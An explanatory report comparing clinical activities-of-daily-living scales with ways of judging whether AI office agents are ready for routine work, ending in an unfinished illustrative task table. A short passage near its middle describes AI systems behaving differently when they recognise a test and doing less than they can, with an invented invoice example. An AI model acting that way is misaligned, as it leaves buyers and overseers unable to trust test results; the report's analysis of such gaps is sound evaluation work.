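# Activities of daily living assessment as a template for judging AI deployment readiness

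## What do clinical tests of everyday activities measure?

Functional assessment in medicine measures whether people wash, dress, get out of bed, cook and pay their bills, and whether they need help doing so. A nurse, therapist or social worker goes through a fixed list of such tasks and scores each one. Clinicians call the self-care tasks activities of daily living, or ADL. The more complex tasks of running a household, such as shopping, taking medicines and managing money, are called instrumental activities of daily living. Hospitals use the scores to plan care, researchers use them to compare treatments, and insurers and governments use them to decide who gets paid help. The approach could also serve as a model for deciding whether an AI system is fit for routine work and how much supervision it needs.

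### Before the everyday scales

Medical examinations have long produced a diagnosis and separate measurements of parts of the body and mind, such as the strength of a muscle, how far a joint bends, or how well a patient solves reasoning puzzles. The sociologist Saad Nagi, in *Disability Concepts Revisited* (1991), calls a loss at this level an impairment. A functional limitation is something the body as a whole cannot do, such as reaching overhead. A disability is a limitation in the roles and tasks that other people expect of a person, including self-care. Different impairments can cause the same functional limitation. For example, a person may be unable to lift a heavy weight because of a bad back or a weak heart. Two people with the same impairment can also end up with quite different lives, depending on their homes, their families and how they respond to it.

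Several pressures pushed clinicians towards the everyday end of this chain. In 1935 the British doctor Marjorie Warren took on an infirmary of mostly bedridden patients, many of them labelled "incurable". *Rehabilitation and palliative care* recounts that she assessed each patient systematically and introduced rehabilitation. The Second World War then filled military hospitals with injured soldiers, and *Western Medical Rehabilitation through Time* attributes the first rehabilitation units in those hospitals to the number of casualties. In the United States, laws of 1943 and 1954 brought money and many professions into the field. Meanwhile, benefit programmes continued to decide claims largely from lists of impairments, which Nagi compares to looking for a lost key where the light is instead of where it fell.

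Sources disagree about who first used the term "activities of daily living". StatPearls' *Activities of Daily Living* (2025), a reference text for clinicians, credits the physician Sidney Katz in 1950. Nagi credits George Deaver and Eleanor Brown, a doctor and a physical therapist in New York, in 1945. The historian Bess Williamson, whose research PhysioUpdate (2022) summarised, also found nothing older than Deaver and Brown's 1945 paper, so the earlier date looks right. The first lists reflected daily life at the time. Patients had to wind a wristwatch or use a typewriter, and one New Jersey institute listed the dust mop, sponge mop and furniture duster separately.

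New lists appeared faster than evidence that they worked. According to a 1952 review quoted by Nagi, the field would pass adolescence only once its tests were "properly graded, scored, validated, and normed". Nagi also quotes a 1984 verdict that the field was still preadolescent, except for a very few scales.

### Four scales and the people who made them

Four of these scales matter most for this report. The times and training requirements below come from *Activities of Daily Living Scales*, a comparison by AAPM&R, the American professional body for rehabilitation physicians.

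| Scale | Tasks | Result | Time and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz Index (1963) | Bathing, dressing, going to the toilet, transferring (in and out of bed and chair), continence, feeding | Grade from A (independent in all six) to G (dependent in all six) | Under 5 minutes, no training |
| Barthel Index (1965) | Feeding, bathing, grooming, dressing, bowels, bladder, toilet use, transfers, moving on level ground, stairs | 0 to 100 points, in steps of 5 | 10 minutes, no training |
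| Lawton-Brody scale (1969) | Telephone, shopping, food preparation, housekeeping, laundry, transport, medicines, finances | 0 to 8 points | 10 to 15 minutes, no training |
| Functional Independence Measure, or FIM (1980s) | Eating, grooming, bathing, dressing the upper body, dressing the lower body, toileting, bladder, bowel, three kinds of transfer, walking or wheelchair, stairs; comprehension, expression, social interaction, problem solving, memory | 18 to 126 points | 20 to 45 minutes, certification |

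Katz and his colleagues worked in Cleveland with patients who had broken a hip or had a stroke, and they wanted an objective way to follow such patients over years. They presented their index in *Studies of Illness in the Aged* (1963), based on more than 2,000 evaluations of 1,001 people. Its definitions are strict. *Progress in Development of the Index of ADL* (Katz, Downs and colleagues, 1970) counts a man as dependent in bathing if somebody brings him the water, even if he washes himself. Dressing includes fetching clothes from the closet but not tying shoes. Feeding means getting food from the plate to the mouth, so help with cutting meat does not count against the patient. Katz and his colleagues thought the six tasks belonged together because recovering patients tended to regain them in roughly the order in which children acquire them, which suggested to the team that the index measured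 something biologically basic.

Maryland's three chronic disease hospitals had been scoring long-term patients with the Barthel Index since 1955, according to Wylie (1967), in *Measuring End Results of Rehabilitation of Patients with Stroke*. Mahoney and Barthel published it ten years later in *Functional Evaluation* (1965). A physical therapist and a rehabilitation physician set the points after talking to nurses and doctors about how much each activity mattered to the patient and how far it reduced the need for care, so the items carry different numbers of points. On the form reproduced in the Internet Stroke Center's *The Barthel Index* (2017), independence in getting from bed to chair earns 15 points and independence in bathing earns 5. Wylie acknowledged that a patient can come out of a coma and still score 0, and that a score of 100 covers everyone from a person who barely manages at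 home to one who could hold a skilled job.

Neither index covers money, medicines or the telephone, and a person can wash and dress well but still be unable to live alone. M. Powell Lawton, a psychologist, and Elaine Brody, a social worker, addressed this gap at the Philadelphia Geriatric Center. *Assessment of Older People* (Lawton and Brody, 1969) presents two scales, one with six self-care items adapted from an earlier scale and one with the eight instrumental activities. They wrote both in plain language so that practical nurses and social work aides could do the rating as well as professionals. The original version also reflected the assumptions of 1969, scoring women on all eight instrumental activities but men on only five, because cooking, housekeeping and laundry did not fit the pattern of the other items for men.

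The FIM grew out of a dispute over payment. In 1983 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying acute hospitals according to diagnosis. *Database For Rehab Outcomes Stored At UB Could Set Standard* (Baker, 2000) explains that this could not work for rehabilitation, because treatment there depends on how disabled a patient is as well as on the disease. Two professional associations set up a task force, which reviewed 36 existing scales before agreeing on an instrument (Wright, 2000, *The FIM(TM)*). The University at Buffalo won a federal grant in 1984 to develop the standard, and rehabilitation facilities began using its data service in 1987. By 2000 the database held more than 4 million patients.

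The FIM is meant to measure the burden of care, which is the time and effort a helper must spend to make up for what the patient cannot do. Raters score each of the 18 items from 1 to 7 by how much help the patient needed. Thirteen items are physical and five are cognitive, so a patient who walks well but cannot follow a conversation loses points for this on the FIM but not on the Barthel Index.

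### Did everyday function replace peak performance?

Diagnosis was never a test of peak performance, and tests that measure the most a patient can do are still used. Describing this history as a shift from peak performance to everyday function therefore oversimplifies it.

In a 1970 study, Katz's own group examined patients discharged from a hospital for the chronically ill. Besides scoring each patient on the index, they tested strength and movement with ten manoeuvres per arm and six per leg, with and without resistance. They also gave a standard puzzle test of reasoning and a test of orientation. The strength and movement test predicted who would be walking and who would be getting out of the house two years later about as well as the index did.

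Clinicians still work this way. *Objective motor function assessment using diffusion tensor tractography*, a study from late 2025, draws on routine hospital records in which staff graded muscle strength from 0 to 5 and noted the best of three attempts at a grip test, which is a peak measurement. A 2024 stroke trial, *The Efficacy of Early Rehabilitation Combined with Virtual Reality Training*, graded muscle strength and used the FIM and the Barthel Index. The 2023 review *Physical functioning factors predicting a return home after stroke rehabilitation* covers scales of everyday activities, balance tests and grip strength.

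Everyday scales and diagnostic examinations are both worth keeping because neither can replace the other. Lawton and Brody describe an old man who does not dress himself. He may have lost muscle function after a stroke, he may be severely depressed, or he may live in an institution where the nurses dress everybody because it is quicker. An everyday scale shows that he needs help, but only further examination will show what to treat. Lawton and Brody also note that patients with the same diagnosis of chronic brain syndrome vary widely in what they can manage, and conclude that "function and behavior, rather than diagnosis, should determine the service".

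Their figures support this, though the samples were small. Scores on the instrumental scale correlated at 0.40 with a physician's rating of physical health and at 0.48 with a ten-question test of memory and orientation, in groups of 60 and 74 people. Even the memory test, with the higher correlation, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in how people cope with shopping, cooking and money.

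Early descriptions of the everyday scales were sometimes unclear about whether the scales recorded what patients could do or what they actually did. Wylie wrote that the Barthel Index's makers meant it to describe a patient's "physical capacity" at one moment, but also wrote in the same paper that it gave points for performing activities. Under the later guidelines on the Internet Stroke Center's form, raters should record what the patient does, not what he or she could do.

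### What people do with the scores

One of the earliest uses of these tests, and the most instructive, was at the Philadelphia Geriatric Center, which had converted some row houses into small shared homes for older people who needed some protection but not an institution. Its staff could supply frozen main meals, heavy cleaning and volunteers to go along on shopping trips, but not daily housekeeping, laundry, money management or somebody to hand out medicines. They based the entry requirement on these limits. An applicant needed the top grade in all six self-care tasks and in meals, medicines and money, while the second grade was enough for the telephone, shopping, housekeeping, laundry and transport. Because the pass mark depended on the help available, a house with a visiting nurse could have set a different one.

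Researchers use the scales to follow groups of patients. Katz and colleagues found that most recoveries after a hip fracture came within a year and few came after two. They also compared patients whom a visiting-nurse programme in Cleveland had accepted with those it had turned away. Over the following year, 22% of the accepted patients got worse, compared with 40% of those turned away. The patients turned away had been more dependent to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that the nursing worked. The agency responded by putting resources into research on the value of its services.

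The FIM has also been used for Medicare payment. Its items were added to Medicare's assessment form for rehabilitation hospitals, and the *IRF-PAI Training Manual* (2012) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has instructions for scoring each one. CMS has since removed the FIM from the form, according to AAPM&R's *Measurement Tools*.

A score can matter most to a family when it determines eligibility for long-term care. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Treatment of qualified long-term care insurance*, an American counts as chronically ill if a licensed practitioner certifies that he or she is unable, for at least 90 days, to do at least two of Katz's six activities without substantial help from another person. People with severe cognitive impairment can qualify separately if they need substantial supervision to keep them safe. This second route is necessary because someone with dementia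 may eat and dress unaided and still be in danger alone.

Lawton and Brody would probably have been uneasy with such a mechanical rule. They ended their paper by hoping that scales would "aid, but not substitute for" evaluation and planning, which also had to take into account the available resources and old people's own wishes.

### Why the comparison with AI suggests itself

The AI results that make headlines are mostly peak results. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang-Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). The same month, *Introducing Claude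 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that tests difficult reasoning across many disciplines. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers compare models. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the full set was 8%.

The proof and the exam score show different kinds of peak performance. A proof has to come out right only once. Failed attempts use computing time, and a proof checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. The exam score is an average over many questions, so luck matters less, but the questions were chosen because they are hard, and each requires an answer rather than an action such as sending an email or changing a file.

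For example, the manager of a small firm might want to buy an office agent to enter invoices, answer suppliers and move meetings. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or an email account, over many steps. The manager needs to know how often the agent enters a plain invoice correctly in the firm's own software, who has to step in when it doesn't, and how many hours a week the checking will take. The Yang-Mills proof is relevant to that decision as grip strength is to whether a patient can go home. Both are real evidence of ability, but neither shows how much help will be needed.

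Clinical scales can use a short list of tasks to assess how well someone manages everyday life partly because human abilities tend to fail in a familiar order, an advantage the manager lacks. StatPearls notes that people usually need help with shopping and money before they need help with washing and eating. Nobody can assume that an AI system's abilities follow such an order. A system that can settle half a Millennium Prize problem may or may not be able to process invoices unsupervised.

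## Does being able to do a task mean doing it in everyday use?

In 1967, Wylie described the Barthel Index as a record of both what patients could do and what they did, but there were no agreed terms for the difference until the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced them in its 2001 International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF). Researchers have since put motion sensors on patients and found that their walking often improves in the clinic while they walk no more at home than before. AI coding agents show a gap too, since they write code that passes automated tests but that the software's maintainers would reject. The causes of the two gaps only partly overlap, and the gaps call for different remedies.

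### Capacity and everyday performance

The ICF separates impairments from problems with tasks. It defines an impairment much as Nagi did, as a loss or marked abnormality in a body function or structure. Clinicians rate tasks separately and can give each one two ratings.

One rating is for capacity, which WHO's guide to the classification (2007) defines as the highest level at which a person will probably function at a given moment. The clinician rates it in a standard environment, without personal help or assistive devices, so that results from different places are comparable. The other rating is for what the person does in their usual environment, including any devices and helpers that are part of it. WHO calls this "performance", but in AI that word usually means a benchmark score, so "everyday performance" avoids confusion.

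The capacity and performance ratings both run from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). Someone might have a capacity rating of 2 for washing the whole body, meaning moderate difficulty unaided, but a performance rating of 1, meaning mild difficulty at home, perhaps because they have a bath seat and a grab rail. If the performance rating is worse, WHO concludes that something in the person's surroundings is a barrier. CDC's *The ICF* (2024), an overview on the US public health agency's website, repeats WHO's advice to use the gap to decide what to change in a person's environment. That advice is too simple because it attributes the whole gap to the environment.

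Thomas Glass, in *Conjugating the "Tenses" of Function* (1998), distinguished three kinds of function. Hypothetical function is what people say they can do, experimental function is what they can do when tested, and enacted function is what they do in daily life. The distinction is useful because self-reports are easy to collect but can mislead, even when people are asked what they do rather than what they can do. Waddell and Lang (2016) noted several studies in which stroke patients reported using a weak arm more in daily life after treatment. Studies with sensors have often found no such increase.

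### Better in the clinic, no more active at home

Lang, Holleran and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement in the Capacity for Activity Versus Improvement in Performance of Activity*, followed 156 people with stroke or Parkinson's disease through ordinary outpatient rehabilitation at five clinics. They tested each person around admission and then every month. They measured capacity by walking speed or, for stroke patients working on a weak arm, by the Action Research Arm Test, in which the patient grasps and moves objects. To measure everyday performance, they had patients wear sensors that either counted daily steps or compared use of the weak arm with use of the other.

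The researchers modelled each person's results over time and counted a change as an improvement if it was larger than one standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate. By that standard, 59% of participants improved in capacity but not in everyday performance, 20% improved in both and 21% in neither. One person improved in everyday performance alone. About three-quarters of the people who improved in the clinic therefore showed no such improvement outside it. This mismatch was more common for walking, in both diseases, than for arm use after stroke.

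One standard error is a lenient threshold. Daily activity also varies a lot from day to day, so a real gain may be harder to detect with a sensor than with a stopwatch. Some of the 59% may therefore have become more active without the sensors registering it. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement in capacity was due to therapy.

A smaller study found that daily activity stayed flat and then fell. Kuendig, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *Three weeks of rehabilitation improves walking capacity but not daily physical activity*, observed 24 people with multiple sclerosis at a Swiss rehabilitation centre. The patients had physiotherapy five times a week, plus strength and endurance training, but nothing aimed specifically at their daily activity. The median distance they could walk in two minutes rose by 17 metres, from 84 to 101, which is nearly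 twice the smallest change that earlier research had identified as meaningful.

At home, the same patients wore a motion sensor on a belt for a week at a time. It recorded a median of 291 minutes of physical activity per day before rehabilitation and 267 minutes per day one week after, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the three-month follow-up, the median was 262 minutes, and the drop was significant. Eighteen of the 24 patients were less active than at the start. The season may explain part of this, since the first recordings date from September and October and the last from December to early February.

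*Walking Capacity and Daily Movement Behaviours After Ischemic Stroke* (Ezeugwa, Iyizoba and colleagues, November 2026) reports more mixed results. It compared 19 people in the first week after a stroke with 25 others who were two weeks to three months past theirs. The later group walked faster, at 0.89 metres per second against 0.71, but both groups were sedentary for about 12 hours a day, roughly four-fifths of their waking time.

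Within each group, however, the faster walkers spent less time sitting, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the stroke. In the later group, the faster walkers also took more steps. Two other tests, one of endurance and one of getting up from a chair and walking a few metres, showed no such link. The sample was small and the researchers tried many correlations, so the contrast between the tests may be due to chance. Because the two groups contained different people, the study cannot show whether anybody's gains failed to carry over into daily life.

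Pooled results point to a fairly strong link between capacity and daily walking. *Contextual factors associated with walking performance after stroke* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined observational studies of stroke patients outside hospital, who took about 4,300 steps a day on average. Daily steps correlated at 0.60 with walking endurance and at 0.41 with walking speed, although the endurance figure came from only four studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in daily steps associated with each measure, which is 36% for endurance and 17% for speed.

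These correlations are compatible with what Lang and colleagues found. The correlations compare different people, and those who can walk further do tend to walk more. Lang and colleagues followed the same people over time, and improvement during therapy often didn't change their daily routine. A clinic test is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two patients is likely to be more active, but weak evidence that either patient's daily life has changed.

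### Why people do less than they can

Some patients try harder in a test. Miller, Holleran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 clinicians and 10 patients at an American outpatient service for *Perspectives of key stakeholders on integrating wearable sensor technology into rehabilitation care*. One clinician described patients who do well on a walking test because they know the result will go to their doctor or a relative will read it. The same patients are not very active at home, by their own account or their carer's.

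Patients' surroundings can also affect how much they walk. According to Ezeugwa and colleagues, fall-prevention rules, overprotective staff and a tightly organised day can all discourage hospital patients from moving about on their own. After discharge, stairs or the neighbourhood may be the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that patients from more deprived areas took fewer steps, but the correlation was only −0.15. Patients' confidence in their own ability to manage was more closely related to daily steps, with a correlation of 0.30. The direction of influence is unclear in both cases, and walking more may itself make people more confident.

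There is little evidence that tiredness or low mood explains why people do less in everyday life than they are able to, although both are plausible explanations and Kuendig and colleagues suggest them. The patients in their study reported less fatigue and better mood after rehabilitation but moved no more than before. In Zhang's pooled results, neither fatigue nor depression had a statistically significant correlation with daily steps.

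Trials that directly tried to change people's habits provide better evidence about causes. *Effectiveness of Physical Rehabilitation Interventions on Walking Capacity and Wearable Sensor–Derived Performance* (Ezeugwa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 randomised trials in people with stroke. Some trials tested exercise, others tested behaviour change techniques such as setting goals, tracking one's own activity and getting feedback on it, and some combined the two.

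Exercise alone improved walking speed by 0.36 standard deviations and endurance by 0.41, compared with control groups. Behaviour change alone had no detectable effect on either, but it raised daily steps by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for exercise alone. The difference in steps was not statistically significant, so the trials don't establish that behaviour change is better than exercise at getting people to walk more. They do suggest that people can start walking more without becoming better at walking, so capacity was probably not all that held these patients back.

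Therapists may also have focused on improving clinic test results. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 21% of clinicians' written goals concerned activity in daily life.

### Code that passes the tests

Software allows a similar comparison for AI, because automated tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each proposal and decides whether to merge it into the software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark of that name as 500 problems from the issue lists of 12 Python projects. An agent gets credit for a problem if its change passes tests that came with the original human fix, and no maintainer reviews the change.

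METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared such tests with human judgement twice. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Researchers ran the projects' tests, then read the code from one attempt per task to judge whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. The code often did what the task required but was not usable as it stood.

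In these 18 cases the researchers themselves stood in for the maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so they also reviewed human-written changes as a baseline.

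METR found that, after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At that rate, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable change about 30% of the time. A daily.dev summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality among the reasons for rejection.

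METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the agents could do, because a human developer whose proposal is turned down can read the maintainer's comments and try again, and the agents had no such chance. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that automated tests can also be too strict, failing a correct solution because they were written to check one particular fix. A benchmark score can therefore be too high for some changes and too low for others, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

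### Why an AI system may fall short of its test score

METR's two comparisons are mainly about tests that omit part of the job. The reviewers judged the same code that the automated tests were run on, so the agent cannot have behaved differently for one than for the other. The tests left out much of what a maintainer cares about, such as whether the next programmer will be able to read the code. Clinicians also have this problem, which is separate from the gap between capacity and everyday performance. The Barthel Index, for example, omits managing money and medicines, which Lawton and Brody covered in a separate scale of more complex tasks.

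A difference in setting, by contrast, is what the ICF's two ratings are meant to capture. A workplace can make an agent's job harder, through vague instructions or unfamiliar software, but it can also make the job easier. Reviewers' comments would count as help in the ICF's sense, and an agent that receives them might well do better in a real project than METR's figures suggest.

The line between an AI system and its environment is harder to draw. WHO wants clinicians to rate capacity without devices, but an agent without its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, could not open a file. Clinical researchers don't always follow this rule either, and Kuendig's patients took the two-minute walking test with their usual walking aids. For AI, the choice of scaffold can affect the score. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February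 2026, so results from before and after that date may differ even for the same model. Anyone choosing an agent for real work needs results for the combination of model and scaffold they will use.

An AI system may also do less than it can. For instance, a model might complete less of a task because of how the instructions describe it, even with the same tools and surroundings.

This would resemble the patient who can walk but stays in the chair, though mostly in the results. Fear of falling or a flight of stairs cannot explain a shortfall in software, and there is no particular reason to expect a remedy such as goal setting to carry over. Steps per day also have no obvious AI counterpart, because an office agent usually works only when somebody gives it a task, so how much it does in a week depends largely on the staff. A closer parallel is between patients who walk better when a doctor will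 see the result and AI systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

An invented example shows how a buyer could tell these causes apart. The small firm's manager tries the office agent on 100 sample invoices, and an automatic check of the totals passes 95. A bookkeeper then finds that 10 of those 95 are entered in the wrong account. The automatic check didn't cover accounts, so the manager should add them. Next, the agent processes the same invoices in the firm's own software, where half the suppliers appear twice under different spellings, and the bookkeeper accepts only 70. The drop from 85 to 70 comes from the setting, and tidying the supplier list may recover some of it.

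Finally, the manager reruns the same invoices in the same software, but adds a line to the instructions saying that an auditor will read the entries. If the bookkeeper now accepts 80, and keeps accepting about 80 over enough repeats to rule out luck, the agent could have done better all along, which work on the supplier list would not have revealed.

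## Which everyday tasks belong in the test?

A firm might give an office agent many tasks, such as entering invoices, and nobody can test them all. The makers of clinical scales had the same problem. People do hundreds of different things in a week, but Katz's index has only six items and the FIM has 18. The tasks on these scales come up often, and somebody has to do them. Each has a definite beginning and end, and a rater can watch it or check what people report about it.

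### How clinicians chose their items

Someone who can no longer get to the toilet needs help several times a day, whereas nobody has to take over for someone who gives up chess. One of the FIM's scoring rules relies on this kind of necessity. CMS's *The Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility* (2004), an earlier edition of the training manual, has no "not applicable" answer. For some items, staff may enter 0 on admission if neither the patient nor a helper did the activity during the assessment period, usually three days. According to the manual, this should be rare for most items. A patient may well go three days without climbing stairs, but not without eating or being washed.

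Frequent tasks take up more of a helper's time and give raters more evidence. Katz and colleagues asked about the previous two weeks, which is long enough to cover many baths and meals. A yearly tax return matters too, but it would usually fall outside those two weeks.

Their observers could check some of what people told them. An observer could ask a patient to show her the bathroom, or the medicines in another room. On the way she could see how he got out of his chair and walked, and judge whether his account of bathing and dressing was believable.

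According to its manual, the FIM has "only a minimum number of items" by design, because it is a basic indicator of how severe a disability is and staff need to complete it quickly enough to collect data on large groups of patients. Hospitals may also record other things, such as whether a patient can take medicines or use the telephone, but they may not change the FIM itself.

### Where a task begins and ends

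Katz's rules exclude tying shoes from dressing and cutting meat from feeding, details that matter when two raters disagree about a patient. The form offered three descriptions for each task. The middle one for feeding was a patient who eats unaided except for help with cutting meat or buttering bread. Each task was graded only as independent or dependent, and this patient counted as independent in feeding. Katz and colleagues kept the middle description because it made observers notice small differences, which they believed made the ratings more consistent.

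The FIM's eating item, by contrast, includes cutting meat, buttering bread, opening containers and pouring drinks. A stroke patient with one good hand who needs help only with cutting meat is therefore independent in feeding on Katz's index, but scores 5 out of 7 for eating on the FIM, which means they need a helper. Both rules make sense for their purpose, because Katz was interested in basic biological functions, while the FIM measures the burden of care, which includes help with cutting meat.

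Good boundaries also stop one problem from lowering a patient's score twice. Katz scored toileting separately from continence, so a patient who has occasional accidents but manages the toilet alone is still independent in toileting. FIM raters likewise ignore whether a patient can reach the toilet when they score bladder management, because other items cover that. Some of the FIM's boundaries are very detailed. Grooming covers teeth, hair, hands, face and either shaving or make-up, but not flossing, shampooing or deodorant, and bathing excludes washing the back.

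Katz's paper contradicts itself on how to grade patients who need a little help. Its table of definitions counts a patient as independent in bathing if he needs help only with washing his back, but the text classes this intermediate level of help as dependent. The same contradiction applies to help with tying shoes. A rater who followed the text would give some patients a worse grade than one who followed the table.

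Later users have made further changes. *Activities of daily living in older community-dwelling persons* (Hopman-Rock, van Hirtum and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 140 articles and found 51 different instruments, including one called the Prayer ADL list. Several versions of Katz's list were in use, with different wording and numbers of items. Two articles used a five-item version with grooming in place of getting in and out of bed. Two scores on "the Katz" may therefore not be comparable.

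### Items that suit some people better than others

The Lawton-Brody scale assumes that people have at some point done the tasks on its list. Dufournet, Moutet and colleagues (2021), in *Proposition of a corrected measure of the Lawton instrumental activities of daily*, checked this with 2,391 patients at French memory clinics by adding the answer "has never done". They found that 69% of the men and 17% of the women had never done at least one of the activities. Sixty-one percent of the men and under 1% of the women had never done laundry, and a third of the men had never prepared meals. Under the usual scoring, a man who has never done a task loses points as if he had lost the ability to do it.

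The French team's correction leaves out whatever a person has never done and rescales the rest to eight points. If *a* is the number of activities never done, then

corrected score = 8 × usual score / (8 − *a*).

A man who has never cooked, cleaned or done laundry but manages four of the other five activities scores 4 under the usual method and 8 × 4/5 = 6.4 after the correction. Across the sample, the correction cut the gap between women's and men's average scores from 1.23 points to 0.56.

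Which score is better depends on the decision. A doctor looking for signs of dementia wants to know which abilities the man has lost, so laundry, which he never regularly did, shouldn't count against him. A social worker deciding whether he can live alone after his wife's death should use the 4, because somebody will now have to cook and do laundry for him.

Other researchers still follow the 1969 practice of scoring men on only five of the eight activities. Nisar, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Factors and Prevalence of Functional Dependence Assessed by the Barthel Index*, did so in a study of 257 older people in Srinagar, India, on the grounds that most Indian households keep to traditional gender roles. They still asked everyone about all eight activities, and found no significant difference between men and women in cooking, housework and laundry, the three left out of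 the men's scores. The big differences were in activities scored for everyone. 42% of women and 14% of men depended on others to use the telephone, and 22% of women and 3% of men depended on others to handle money.

Some of that gap may reflect health, since the women were also more often dependent in self-care. But some of the women may never have managed the household's money, and leaving out cooking and laundry for men doesn't correct for that.

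An institution can distort an item in the same way. *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, a study of care homes in Poland and Slovakia, cautions that residents may not cook, shop or clean simply because of how the home is run. Katz and colleagues had encountered hospitals that required a nurse to supervise every shower, which made patients look more dependent than they were. Likewise, an office agent without permission to send email would fail an email item because of a setting in the firm's software.

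Basic items have a different weakness. Most people pass them, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Hopman-Rock and colleagues rated an instrument poorly if more than 15% of respondents got the highest or lowest possible score. They cite data in which 97% of people aged 65 to 74 were independent in eating, and 66% of those aged 85 and over were independent in bathing. They conclude that bathing is the more sensitive item, which is plausible, but the figures come from different age groups, so age must account for some of the difference.

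A ceiling effect is a serious problem for a researcher comparing two exercise classes for healthy pensioners, because nearly everyone scores full marks before the classes start. It matters much less to a family wondering whether a parent needs a carer. Similarly, an item that every AI agent passes can't be used to rank them, but a firm about to let an agent handle its email still needs to know that the agent passes, and to check again when the developer changes the model.

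### What robotics researchers took from the clinic

The nearest precedents in technology come from robotics. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living*, Petrich, Jin and colleagues (2021) wanted to know which tasks a robot arm on a wheelchair should learn first. They began with the clinical lists, including Katz's and Lawton and Brody's, then looked for data on how often people do each task. Most of the 30 or so public datasets they examined did not cover a full day. They relied on two datasets for frequencies, one from three people who wore cameras for a combined 79 days and one from sensors built into household objects.

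Opening and closing doors was the most frequent task, at 94 times a day. In the camera data, eating and drinking occurred 8.8 times a day and hand washing 4.7 times. The figure for doors includes cupboards and drawers because a robot arm would approach them all in the same way. A task's frequency therefore depends partly on how researchers define it.

The results also depend on how the activities were recorded. The cameras took about two pictures a minute and missed many quick door openings, while the household sensors mostly missed phone use. Both datasets recorded able-bodied adults, who may not do the same things as people who need a robot arm.

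The counts showed that people wash their hands often, but Petrich and colleagues knew of no robotics group that had attempted it. They also judged importance separately from feasibility. Using the toilet is a high priority, but it requires moving a person's weight, which these arms cannot do. Petrich and colleagues still listed it as essential and noted that other devices exist for it. A test for office agents should likewise include what the job requires, even if current agents are bad at it.

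Asking people which tasks they want help with gives yet another list. Petrich and colleagues cite a survey of 67 users of robot arms. Caregivers favoured essentials such as taking medicines, while users who did not yet have the arm wanted help with picking up dropped objects and with leisure. Once they had it, their interest shifted towards work.

*Conjugated Capabilities* (Mandischer, Füller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a rehabilitation scale to divide factory work between people and machines. The scale, a German standard called IMBA, rates 70 main abilities, such as reaching, gripping and lifting. Planners rate a job's demands on the same scale and subtract the worker's score from each demand. A positive result is a deficit, and a negative one is a reserve.

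Suppose a job requires a score of 4 for reaching and 1 for bending, and the worker scores 2 for reaching and 4 for bending. The worker can lean forward to make up for the short reach, so the planner raises the demand on bending, lowers the demand on reaching and recalculates. If the deficits disappear, the worker can do the job without the machine's help.

Mandischer and colleagues' data also show a drawback of a long list. They could use only 476 of the 1,040 patient profiles recorded at the end of rehabilitation, because the rest had scores that were missing or almost identical throughout. They explain that most of the 70 abilities have nothing to do with a given patient's illness, so therapists often enter the same value for everything or leave items blank. They used the links between abilities to design a shorter test of 24 movement sequences, but had yet to turn these into actual distances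 and movements for patients to perform.

IMBA scores abilities, such as reaching and gripping, whereas Katz scores whole tasks. Ability scores let a planner consider jobs the worker has never tried, provided that they predict success at the job. The proposal covers only physical work at a fixed workstation and leaves out mental abilities. Nobody has shown that an office agent that scores well on reading tables and doing arithmetic will enter an invoice correctly, so it is safer to test such agents on whole tasks.

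### A battery for an office agent

AI companies publish data on what people use their systems for, which gives a rough idea of how common different tasks are. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its model Claude by what they produced. Among work conversations, 20% produced documents and reports, 9% explanations, 7% email drafts, and 6% analyses and summaries. Gizmodo reports that in an earlier study of ChatGPT, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task or create something at work as outside it.

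These figures have gaps, as the robotics recordings do. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI says it probably understates business use as a result. Anthropic's percentages come from conversations and leave out companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. An earlier edition of Anthropic's index found that office and administrative tasks made up a larger share of that kind of use.

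OpenAI describes one such chain of tasks in its own sales team. An agent researches potential customers, scores them against a set of criteria, emails the promising ones and updates the customer database.

The battery below is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has validated it.

| Item | Done when | Not part of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine email | The sender has a correct reply to every question asked | Elegant style |
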